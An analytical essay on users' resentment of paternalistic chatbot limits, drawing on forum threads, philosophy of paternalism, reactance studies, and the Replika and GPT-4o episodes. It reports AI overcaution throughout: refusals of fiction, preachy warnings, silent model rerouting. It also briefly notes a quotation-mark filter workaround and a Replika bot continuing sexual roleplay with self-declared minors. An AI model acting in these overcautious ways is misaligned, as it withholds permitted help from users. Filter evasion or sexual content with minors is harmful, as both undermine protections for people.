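# User resistance to paternalistic limits on AI chatbots, and what it means for their design

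## What limits do chatbots place on users, and when is a limit paternalistic?

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the companies that run these chatbots restrict what they will do. A limit, or guardrail, is anything a provider does to stop or change a chatbot's response to a user's request. Some users resent these limits and often complain that providers treat competent adults as if they could not judge for themselves. Philosophers call such treatment paternalism, which means restricting a person's choices without their consent and for their own good. Whether a given limit is paternalistic depends on what it does to the user and whom it protects.

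In October 2025, a user was playing out a story with ChatGPT in which the user's character picked a lock. By the user's account, ChatGPT declined to give technical details of how a lock works, then continued the story with the character knocking on the door, because knocking was more respectful. Ledrake had complained in *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that ChatGPT could no longer tell fictional violence from real intent, and other writers joined in. One had lost a scene over hand-holding. Another was writing about a parasitic magical creature and could not get a scene with "possession-style speech". Several wrote that ChatGPT was treating them like children. The thread is good evidence of what people object to, but not of how often such things happen, because these are angry people describing their own worst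 experiences.

### How providers build limits

Developers train some limits into the model by rewarding some kinds of answer and penalising others, until it refuses certain requests without further prompting. OpenAI publishes the behaviour it is aiming for in a document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) illustrates many of its rules with sample replies, some marked compliant and others marked as violations. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can lag behind the rules or accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts them. A user who gets a strange refusal therefore has no easy way to tell whether it comes from a policy or a bug.

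Models also follow written instructions while in use. Both OpenAI and businesses that build products on its models can insert messages into the conversation that the user never sees. OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions. Fixed rules that nobody in the conversation can override come first, followed by rules that only OpenAI can adjust, then the business's instructions, then the user's. Defaults come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate gets swearing without having to request it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the most serious prohibitions unchanged and the ranking fundamentally the same.

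Filters are separate programs that scan what the user types or the model writes, and block anything in a forbidden category. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* describes an early study of ChatGPT's filter for violence, sexuality and hate speech. The researchers found that the filter blocked material that television permits.

With safety routing, the provider switches to a more cautious model when it judges a conversation sensitive. When OpenAI introduced this in ChatGPT, the switch was temporary and worked message by message, according to Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. Subscribers could not turn it off and could not easily tell when it happened. Providers also vary their rules by age. OpenAI applies additional safeguards to users under 18, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August revision that clarified which kinds of relational interaction are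 appropriate for teenagers.

Users see only the result of all this, so their guesses about the cause are unreliable. Ledrake blamed a filter that reacts to words and ignores context. That may be right for some of the cases in the thread, but it fits the lock-picking story badly, because a filter can block a passage but does not write a politer one. The politer version, with a knock on the door, more probably came from the model's own training or instructions.

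### Refusals, warnings and lectures

A refusal is a response that does not deliver what the user asked for, with or without a reason. Much of the anger in the forum thread was instead about lectures and weakened content. One poster predicted that a request for a recipe would soon bring a disclaimer and a lecture about knives. Others got scenes so flattened that they no longer wanted them. UChicago Computer Science reported on a team that read more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in AI tools and found similarly mixed experiences. Users generally thought that the tools blocked plainly malicious content well but also kept catching innocent creative work, including violence in historical and fantasy fiction.

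OpenAI treats some of these habits as faults in their own right. In one sample exchange, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply supplies the plan, while the reply marked as a violation begins with ethical questions, as though the user had to justify the business before getting any help. OpenAI is more lenient about warnings. In another example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and shows no sign of wanting to build it. The approved reply gives the formula and the answer, then adds that explosives are dangerous, a warning that few people asking a geometry question need.

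A chatbot can also give a warning instead of an answer. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user on a video call shows how they are chopping vegetables and asks whether the technique is right. The approved reply points out that the grip looks loose. A reply that only recommends professional guidance is a refusal, however kind its tone, and OpenAI counts it as a violation because it leaves the question unanswered.

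### What makes a limit paternalistic

Gerald Dworkin writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* that one party acts paternalistically towards another if it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because it believes that doing so will make them better off or in some way promote their good.

Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to specify, and it is also hard to apply to chatbots. He imagines a woman who fears that her husband may be suicidal and hides her sleeping pills from him. She means well and he has not agreed, but the pills are hers, and it is unclear whether she has limited his liberty. A company that will not let its model write a scene is in a somewhat similar position, since a novelist can still write the scene alone or use a competitor's model. But Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has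 a right to have as a clear case of interference. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether users have a right to the model's answers, and paying subscribers and the company's lawyers will probably disagree about that.

Users who accept a chatbot's terms of service have hardly consented to a particular limit they have never heard of, though a provider might argue that they have. Such a limit can still be paternalistic, because Dworkin's condition requires only that consent be absent, not that the user object. A silent switch of models meets this condition, since a user who is unaware of the switch has neither consented nor objected to it.

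The conditions also separate refusals from milder annoyances such as warnings and moral comments. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts warnings as nudges, his and the economist Richard Thaler's term for changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. A warning attached to a full answer is paternalistic only in this weak sense. A moral comment may not be paternalistic at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes paternalism from legal moralism, the idea that the law may prohibit an act because it is wrong, whether or not it harms the person who does it. ChatGPT's preference for knocking looks more like moralism, because it treated picking the lock as disrespectful rather than as harmful to the writer.

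Joel Feinberg, whose work shaped much of the modern debate, asked when the state may use coercion to protect people from themselves. His essay *Legal Paternalism* (Feinberg, 2020), first published in 1971, compared the paternalist state to a parent who claims to know best, which is close to how the forum's writers describe ChatGPT. Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that, for Feinberg, preventing people from harming themselves is a good reason for a criminal prohibition when their choice is not voluntary enough, but never when it is.

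Soft paternalism restricts only choices that are not informed or voluntary, while hard paternalism also restricts those that are. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks another language, a soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does know and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist will let him, but a hard paternalist may still stop him. The distinction is harder to draw than this example suggests, and *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) criticises Feinberg's way of drawing it before considering several others.

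Soft paternalism is difficult to apply in a chatbot, which cannot see the user. OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. A provider that intends only soft paternalism will therefore sometimes guess wrong and restrict an informed adult, who cannot distinguish the restriction from hard paternalism.

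### Six requests, and whom each limit protects

Dworkin's third condition concerns motive, and providers have more than one. OpenAI's three stated goals for its models are to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm "to users or others", and to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. A limit can therefore be meant to protect the user, other people or the company, and it is paternalistic only if it is meant to protect the user.

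If an adult asks for a plan to fast for ten days, a refusal would be about as clear a case of paternalism as a chatbot can offer, because nobody else's health is at stake. For dangerous activities in general, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider the level of risk and how much knowledge or skill the user would need to manage it. This is roughly the test a soft paternalist would apply. Someone who has no idea that a long fast can be medically dangerous resembles the man who does not know the bridge is unsafe, and an eating disorder would cast doubt on whether the choice was voluntary. But refusing someone who knows the risks and is fasting for religious reasons is hard paternalism. If a provider refuses everybody in order to protect people with eating disorders, that is what Dworkin calls impure paternalism, which restricts a larger group than it protects.

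Answering a question about a medication dose also puts the user at risk, partly because the model may get the dose wrong. OpenAI lists incorrect dosages among "execution errors", alongside other failures of competence. The user and the provider both want the right number, so caution about getting it wrong doesn't override anyone's choice. The limit becomes paternalistic when the model could give a reliable figure but withholds it because of what the user might do with it. The company also has a legal reason for caution, since a wrong dose is an obvious ground for a lawsuit.

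When a user asks for a weapon recipe, the people at risk are mostly outside the conversation. Even the user in the forum thread who was furious about political restrictions accepted safety measures against weapons guides and bomb-making. But a refusal in this area may not directly prevent any harm. If a user asks for the volume of the spherical bomb while announcing a plan to build it, OpenAI wants the assistant to refuse a calculation it would do for somebody else. The answer is about 4.2 cubic metres, and the formula is in school textbooks. OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the illicit plan. That reason is about what the assistant appears to stand for, and it fits the company's concern for its reputation at least as well as it fits protecting bystanders.

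Under OpenAI's stated policy, users should be free to criticize a government. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, no idea is inherently off limits for discussion so long as the model is not causing significant harm. The company does prohibit political persuasion that exploits a particular person or group, such as posts designed to stir anti-government feeling among young British adults by playing on their economic anxieties. This rule protects the audience, but it can also restrict a user who is asking only on his own behalf. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father says how he is thinking of voting and asks the assistant to change his mind. The approved reply offers general arguments for the other candidate but declines to tailor them to him. This looks like a clear case of paternalism, because he has consented and is the only person the reply would persuade. OpenAI's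 explanation is that anyone could otherwise get around the rule by posing as the person they want to manipulate. A limit can also protect OpenAI's ability to operate in a jurisdiction, as when local law requires it to leave something out of an answer. In that case, its policy is to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

The complaint that chatbots treat adults like children is most literal when they refuse to write erotic stories about adults. OpenAI's October 2025 rules barred explicit erotica outside certain contexts, such as scientific or artistic ones. The approved reply to a request for a sex scene on a train was a steamy story without the explicit parts. OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to allow more "in age-appropriate contexts", while still strictly prohibiting sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. It was evidently trying to protect minors who might be using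 the product and real people who might be depicted without their agreement. An adult who asks for a scene between two invented adults belongs to neither group. That adult has a grievance, but it is about being restricted to protect others, or to protect the company from embarrassment.

The user's age affects how paternalistic it is for a chatbot to refuse to play their romantic partner. If the user is fifteen, the refusal protects them, and Mill thought the usual presumption against paternalism did not apply to children. If the user is a lonely adult, the worry is usually emotional dependence, and refusing for that reason is fully paternalistic. A provider that cannot tell whether the user is an adult may also refuse adults in order to protect teenagers, and an adult would see the same message whichever reason the provider had.

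This explains much of the misunderstanding in the forum thread. People wrote of being coddled and infantilised, but many of the limits they described had little to do with protecting them. Limits on lock-picking instructions, for example, protect other people's homes. Some posters partly recognised this. One agreed that safety for minors was vital but objected to paying for it, and another supposed that OpenAI was afraid of lawsuits. They had some reason to be suspicious, since a company may prefer to say that a limit protects users when it protects the company from a lawsuit, and outsiders can seldom check.

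Whether a limit is paternalistic determines which remedies could work. Ledrake asked for an adult mode in which verified users would accept full responsibility for their content. This is a serious proposal for the ten-day fast, since an informed adult can consent to a risk that only they bear. For the erotic story, verification would address the concern about minors. But an adult mode would not protect the people near a would-be bomb-maker, who could also be a verified adult and accept responsibility.

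## Why do some users resent limits meant to protect them?

Many users are angrier about what a refusal implies about them, or about not knowing why they were refused, than about losing the answer. A chatbot can provoke this anger even when the limit is sensible.

### What users complain about

The most practical complaint is that limits get in the way of legitimate work. In *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, another thread on OpenAI's user forum, a novelist could no longer use ChatGPT even for editing because it would "redact or neuter" the text. Another user was designing a game with achievements that involved the word "suicide", and every mention of it brought up a helpline. A friendlier refusal would not solve the problem, because these users would still lack the help they needed.

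Other users take offence at what the chatbot seems to assume about them. Ledrake complained that ChatGPT treated a character's private thought, "I'm going to kill them!", as a real threat. A writer on the other thread had characters change into sports clothes for a military exercise. ChatGPT replied that it could not include anything "meant to be sexually suggestive", though the writer said that nothing in the scene was.

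A limit can also suggest that the user is incompetent. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people in the United States about refusals in conversations about mental health, and interviewed 16 of them. One man had told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, though when he was younger he could have a couple without feeling it. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He found this "infantilizing" because he already knew he could see a doctor.

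Some users feel judged rather than underestimated. One wrote "GPT=priest now" in *Emotional Safety Guardrails Are Destroying Trust*, a third forum thread. A woman interviewed by Tang and colleagues remembered feeling shame when a chatbot told her she was "bringing up something inappropriate". This complaint is not really about access, since a chatbot can moralise and still give the answer.

Refusals can hurt more when the person is already upset. The post that opened the third thread compares ChatGPT's loss of warmth to "treating loneliness with silence". Another man Tang and colleagues interviewed had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, and he became angry and sad when it would not go on talking. A mental health professional in the same study warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Too much concern can also upset people.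 A forum user imagined somebody who mentions stress about a deadline, gets a suicide hotline number, and starts to wonder whether something is badly wrong with them.

But the man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT "did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance", and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which made the advice easier for him to follow than for others in the study. The survey, which included 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, provides tentative evidence of a similar change over time. Participants read about refusals that other people had reported and rated the effects on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. They rated the effect over the first few hours at 3.49, slightly harmful, and the lasting effect at 4.07, about neutral. Participants were guessing about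 other people's lives, but their ratings are a reason not to judge a limit only by how angry users are at the time.

Users also resent limits that they cannot see or predict. Users who aren't told the rules try to guess them, as one writer in Ledrake's thread did when advising the others, "Don't use the words 'drip' or 'wet'." *Technically Love* (2026) found similar guesswork in Reddit posts about romances with AI. When a companion's replies became shorter or shallower, users often blamed a model update or stricter censorship without knowing which. The woman who had felt shame told Tang and colleagues that she had still come to prefer blunt refusals, because a gentle change of subject was "camouflaged" and she could not work out what had set it off.

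Secrecy also makes users suspicious of companies' motives. An interviewee in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of AI companion users, thought company leaders were presenting a cost-cutting redesign as "benevolent paternalism".

The last complaint is about fairness. A paying subscriber in Ledrake's thread asked OpenAI not to punish adults "for the actions of a few", and the post about lost warmth asked why it would punish millions "to address edge cases". Both object to what Dworkin calls impure paternalism. More polite wording would not answer this objection, and neither would an honest explanation, which would be that the user is being restricted to protect somebody else.

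Most of these people want some limits. The post about warmth called filters "absolutely necessary" against encouragement of self-harm, dangerous instructions and exploitation. One companion user in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* supported intervention over suicide or paedophilia but opposed guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI".

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) offers a rough count of how common these complaints are, which forum posts cannot provide, from a small survey of people who use chat assistants. Censorship, which included over-refusals and blocked creative work, was among the top two frustrations, alongside hallucination, the invention of plausible falsehoods. Censorship came up in 26 answers, or 15.3 per cent, so the furious writers on OpenAI's forum are probably a minority, though not a negligible one.

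### Reactance

According to the psychological theory of reactance, people feel angry and want to resist when they think someone is taking a freedom from them, even through advice or rules that would do them good. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (2015), a review of the research, traces the theory to the psychologist Jack Brehm in 1966.

Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025), in *When Visual Communication Backfires*, describe a sequence with four parts. The first is a freedom that people believe they have. For example, a novelist who has written crime scenes with ChatGPT for a year will take it for granted that a character may threaten somebody. The second is a threat to that freedom, meaning anything that makes it harder to exercise. A refusal clearly qualifies, but so does social pressure, so a warning or unwanted advice may be enough.

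The threat produces reactance, which researchers measure as a combination of anger and critical thoughts about the message. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* reports that a meta-analysis of 20 studies supported treating the two as intertwined rather than separate. This matches the forum threads, where anger and argument are hard to separate.

Finally, people try to restore the freedom. They can do so directly, by doing what they were discouraged from doing. One forum user reported that ChatGPT would still edit mature stories if the text was inside quotation marks. People can also restore it indirectly, for example by rejecting the message or insulting whoever sent it. A writer who calls ChatGPT a priest still doesn't get the scene, but rejects the chatbot's authority over them.

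The theory also helps explain why so many complaints compare ChatGPT with its own past. Users in the second thread remembered when it had barely any guardrails, and one recalled that the restrictions had eased that April, so they were defending something they had recently had. Users who protested OpenAI's withdrawal of its model GPT-4o expressed the same sense of loss. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one user compared the company to a "tyrant parent".

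Small differences in presentation can trigger reactance. In two experiments with 240 and 259 participants, Bünzli and colleagues showed people posters about cutting carbon emissions and varied the pictures. A man photographed from below made people feel more pressured than the same man at eye level, and an angry face had a similar effect compared with a happy one. Political conservatives also felt more threatened than liberals by all the posters, though the posters' subject may partly explain this. Some chatbot users will probably resent almost any limit, however carefully a company presents it.

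Lack of explanation makes resentment worse, at least with thermostats. *Don't touch that dial* tested reactions to a smart thermostat that changed its own setting. Average anger was 1.77 when people got no justification for the change and 1.49 when they did, and people also had more critical thoughts when they got none. These differences are modest, and there was weaker evidence that people felt a greater threat to their freedom. Still, the results fit the complaints about hidden limits, and a writer has more reason to be annoyed when a chatbot silently drops a scene than when a room is slightly too cold.

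### When a chatbot tells people what to do

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested reactance to a chatbot directly. Each of 158 participants in the United States imagined two situations, one about their own life (diet, sleep or money) and one about society (travel, saving water or voting). In the diet scenario, participants imagined that they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat better, but now intended to have a large fast-food meal. They told the chatbot their plan, and it tried to correct them.

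Each participant received one of three styles of correction. The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese." The polite one might say "I respect your choice" and ask whether the person had considered a salad. The third made a blunt remark as if by accident and then corrected itself, repeatedly using "um" and "I mean". Participants rated their reactions on seven-point scales and described in their own words how the message had affected their plans. A researcher who did not know which style each person had received then sorted these descriptions.

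| Reaction | Direct | Polite | Feigned slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Perceived threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Answers describing no effect on the plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Answers describing a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

People felt less angry and less threatened when the chatbot's wording was polite than when it was direct, and the share of answers in which they said they would change their plans was three times as high. But even with the direct chatbot, average anger was well below the middle of the scale. Direct wording made most people slightly more irritated and a few openly defiant.

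The defiant participants behaved much as Brehm's theory predicts. One wrote "I don't want a technological parent", and felt like staying up to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". So a user can resent a limit without thinking it is wrong. This reaction is more striking because the person in the scenarios had already decided to follow the recommendation, and the chatbot was only holding them to their own plan. Others objected to the subject as well as the tone, including one who thought the chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not".

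Politeness did not work on everyone. Several people called the polite chatbot condescending or patronising, and one said it "sounded like a parent telling you not to". Many more found it bland. The polite example messages that Cox and colleagues print are longer than the direct ones and often include a reason, such as a smaller carbon footprint, so politeness may not fully explain their effect.

The experiment tested lifestyle advice in imagined scenarios, and the chatbot refused nothing, so participants could still order the pizza. In theory, a refusal should provoke more reactance because it takes an option away. A novelist who is refused help with a chapter also has more at stake than someone imagining dinner. Separate experiments have compared styles of refusal, and *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions.

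Some users get irritated when a chatbot corrects them. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots tried to persuade Reddit users who had posted toxic comments to be more civil. Appeals to social norms sometimes made participants reflect but often struck them as condescending, and one asked whether the bot's actual purpose was "to piss me off". However, people who post toxic comments may be unusually hard to correct.

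### Face, and why a refusal can feel like an insult

Reactance explains anger at losing a freedom. It is less useful for explaining why the man felt infantilised by advice to see a doctor, because he wasn't trying to do anything the chatbot could prevent. Linguists who study refusals would say the reply threatened his face, the self-image that people want others to respect.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept of face to chatbots. The concept comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman and from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who divided it into positive face, the wish to have one's self-image valued, and negative face, the wish to act without imposition. A refusal threatens both. People who make a request have revealed what they want and usually think it reasonable to ask, so a refusal blocks what they were trying to do and may also suggest that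 they should not have wanted it.

People usually soften a refusal. Someone turning down a dinner invitation will say that they are sorry, that it sounds lovely, and that they have to work late. The excuse matters because it places the blame on the speaker if they are unable to help, on whoever made the rule if a rule forbids it, or on the person who asked if the request is wrong.

Li and colleagues used this reasoning to classify how chatbots refuse. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models from six families, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and collected 3,200 responses. An AI model labelled the responses after the researchers checked its labels against 100 that two of them had assigned by hand. The models declined the request in 77 per cent of cases, not counting the 2 per cent that a safety filter blocked.

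The models justified 70 per cent of these refusals on ethical grounds and gave no reason for another 23 per cent. Only 6 per cent cited the model's own rules and 1 per cent a lack of ability, the two reasons that would have spared the user a moral judgement. No model hedged its refusals, although 55 per cent of refusals offered help with something else and 39 per cent supplied a safer alternative.

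Michele Zappavigna's 2026 article in *New Media & Society* is about what its title calls "moral regulation" in chatbot refusals. Li and colleagues describe Zappavigna as arguing that a moralising refusal explicitly presents the user's request as improper or unacceptable. Users who complain of sermons mean that the chatbot judges their request as well as refusing it.

Recent chatbots mostly do not apologise when they refuse a request. Li and colleagues compared models that OpenAI and Anthropic released over two years. Those from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4 per cent. It is unclear whether the developers intended this or it was a side effect of training for something else.

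The 70 per cent figure probably overstates how much chatbots preach. The ethical category includes any refusal that mentions harm or illegality, so it counts a plain statement that something could injure people as well as a lecture. The prompts were also harmful, and disapproval is a reasonable response to many of them. One asked where to stab a person to paralyse them. The model refused and suggested that a user with thoughts of harming others should see a mental health professional. Li and colleagues criticise this response for implying that the user is ill, but more tact hardly seems warranted given the request.

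Their finding on suicide and self-harm is more troubling. Refusals on this subject were more sympathetic than on others, but about 40 per cent still presented the user's request or intention as wrong. People who are suicidal or self-harming may already be ashamed, and British clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

The study measured the wording of refusals, not users' reactions to it. It also did not examine harmless requests that chatbots refuse by mistake, which are what the forum's writers are angry about. If models use the same moral language for those requests, a novelist who asks for help with a love scene gets a reply suited to someone planning a crime. It is also unclear whether users are worse off without the apologies. GPT-4o, one of the older models in the comparison, gave no reason in 92 per cent of its refusals, so its apologies usually came with a stock phrase.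 Newer models give more explanation, but it is usually that the user has asked for something wrong.

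## What happened when companies restricted chatbots people already used?

If reactance theory is right, a new limit should anger established users more than newcomers. Luka removed sexual roleplay from its companion app Replika in 2023, and OpenAI restricted and then withdrew its model GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026. Many people were attached to these chatbots. Users protested both times, and both companies partly gave way. Much of the anger was about something other than paternalism, although the protests are often cited as evidence that adults resent it.

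### Replika removes erotic roleplay

Luka marketed Replika as "The AI companion who cares". About half of its users had a romantic relationship with their companion, and subscribers could exchange sexual messages with it through a feature called erotic roleplay. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how erotic roleplay ended. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue.

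Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote on Reddit about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and the moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let only users who had joined before 1 February go back to their old companion, including erotic roleplay.

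The regulator had reason to worry. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined users' complaints about Replika and found that 23 of them (2.9 per cent) were about roleplay. The main concern was minors, and some reports suggested that the chatbot often continued a sexual scene after users said they were under age.

By Dworkin's test, the removal was not paternalistic towards most of the people who protested. Luka was trying to protect minors and avoid a fine, and adult subscribers lost erotic roleplay as a result. Its reversal supports this reading, because a company that believed erotic roleplay was bad for adults would be unlikely to restore it to its longest-standing users. Luka chose those users by the date they joined, which does not prove age, so the reversal did more to calm existing customers than to keep minors out.

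Replika users did feel a sense of loss. De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the mood of 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it. People were posting far more overall, but the negative share also rose, from about 25 to 38 per cent, and there was no such rise in the same weeks of 2022. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, which was still under 1 per cent of the total. Many users also behaved like dissatisfied customers, with posts that mentioned a refund rising from 3 to 321.

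The software identified people's feelings only roughly. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts it had classified as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 connected it with losing the companion.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments on what causes this grief. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate, on a scale up to 100, how much they would mourn the original companion. The average rating was 51 if the companion turned cold and rejected them. It fell to 39 if the company also let them return to the old version, but that was still well above the average of 8 when nothing changed and the company offered no such option.

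In another experiment, participants imagined an update that made the companion more capable. It could now talk to thousands more people at once, and was in love with over 600 of them. Mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 when nothing changed. The updates in both experiments were imagined, and neither involved a safety limit. The results suggest that people grieve when a relationship changes for the worse, whatever the company's reason, so grief after an update is weak evidence of whether users resent being protected.

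### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many users loved its warmth, though critics thought it flattered people too readily. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

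Some users took the loss of GPT-4o badly. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through "some of the darkest periods of my life". Others had lost their workflows, or suspected that ChatGPT's new automatic system was sending their questions to cheaper models. Within three days of GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back and to show users which model was answering them. He admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people used for work "was a mistake".

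OpenAI later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It had presented GPT-5 mainly as a better model, but Wu notes that it also listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the improvements, so users had some reason to suspect a protective motive.

### Lai's study of the protest

Lai studied the first days of #keep4o, the campaign on X to save GPT-4o. The sample was 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. It included every public English post with the hashtag that X's search tool returned for 6 to 14 August 2025, except duplicates and posts without text. Two researchers read all the posts and developed ten labels, such as "companionship attribution" for treating the model as a companion. They then reread the posts and marked which labels applied. A label counted only if both researchers chose it,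 and 59 per cent of the posts received no label.

About 27 per cent of posts expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Thirteen per cent of posts expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, which means building the model into one's work. Lai quotes somebody who called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business". Six per cent of posts expressed both attachment and dependency.

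That description fits only a minority of the 13 per cent. Just 55 posts, or 3.7 per cent of the whole sample, had the productivity label. Most of the others were labelled "personal relevance", for people who felt respected, validated or understood by the model. That is closer to attachment than to work, so the study offers less evidence of disrupted work than its summary suggests.

Lai also asked why private disappointment turned into talk of rights. A computer program searched each post for phrases about losing a choice and graded the post from 0 (no such phrases) to 3 (the language of force, such as "forced" or "yanked away"). It also searched for words about rights, such as "democracy" and "consent", and about relationships, such as "grief" and "friend". Among posts that mentioned a lost choice in any way, 27.7 per cent used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of the rest.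 Relationship words were also slightly more common in those posts, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

| Language about losing a choice | Posts | Used rights words | Used relationship words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or only implied (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Forceful (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the 31 posts in the bottom row, 16 of which used rights words, so Lai treats the jump as suggestive. The word lists also overlap, although Lai meant to keep them separate. "Removed without consent" counted as forceful language and "consent" as rights language, so a single phrase may have put some posts in both categories.

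The program also caught only about a tenth of the posts in which human readers found some loss of choice. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the readers found it in roughly 45 per cent of all posts, which would make it a more common theme than emotional attachment. I trust that figure more than the link with rights because it comes from people who read the posts.

The sample cannot show what ChatGPT users in general thought. It includes only people who chose to post under a campaign's hashtag, so it leaves out anyone who liked GPT-5 or disliked it quietly. The ten most active accounts wrote 28 per cent of the posts.

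The nine days of posts that Lai studied ended before OpenAI announced safety routing, so the posters were reacting to the loss of a model, not to a safety measure. The user who compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" was complaining that an option had disappeared from a menu. People evidently use the language of paternalism for commercial decisions too, so it is risky to count such language as opposition to safety limits.

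### Safety routing

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer. OpenAI chose them because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. It also had a legal reason for caution, since it was already facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

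Later that month, users complained that GPT-4o's responses had changed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing the new system. Turley wrote that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" and that the system applied to "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that that category was much broader than acute distress. A soft paternalist could accept switching models for somebody in acute distress, who may be in no state to choose, but switching is harder to justify for an adult who is sad about a divorce and wants to talk to the model they picked.

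Subscribers, who could not turn the routing off, were furious. Nield quotes one who wrote that adults "deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance", and who called the menu of models "basically UI theater". Nield compared it to watching television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, OpenAI suggested that getting the system right would take time and had given itself 120 days to improve it.

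OpenAI changed the arrangement within a week of Turley's statement. On 3 October, it updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, to recognise distress better. OpenAI judged that GPT-5 Instant now handled such conversations as well as the slower reasoning model, and began sending them to GPT-5 Instant when the user had chosen a model without reasoning, such as GPT-4o. Replies became quicker, but GPT-4o users were still switched to a different model.

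There is some evidence that the update made GPT-5 Instant safer. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the document that records a model's safety tests, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. But these figures compare GPT-5 Instant with its own August version, so they do not show how GPT-4o would have answered the same messages, or whether users were better off when OpenAI rerouted their conversations.

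### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the change on 29 January. OpenAI (2026) argued that the reasons for bringing GPT-4o back no longer applied, because its newer models now had more personality, better support for creative work and settings for warmth and tone. It added that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT still had a problem with "unnecessary refusals" and "overly cautious or preachy responses", and repeated its promise of a version for adults.

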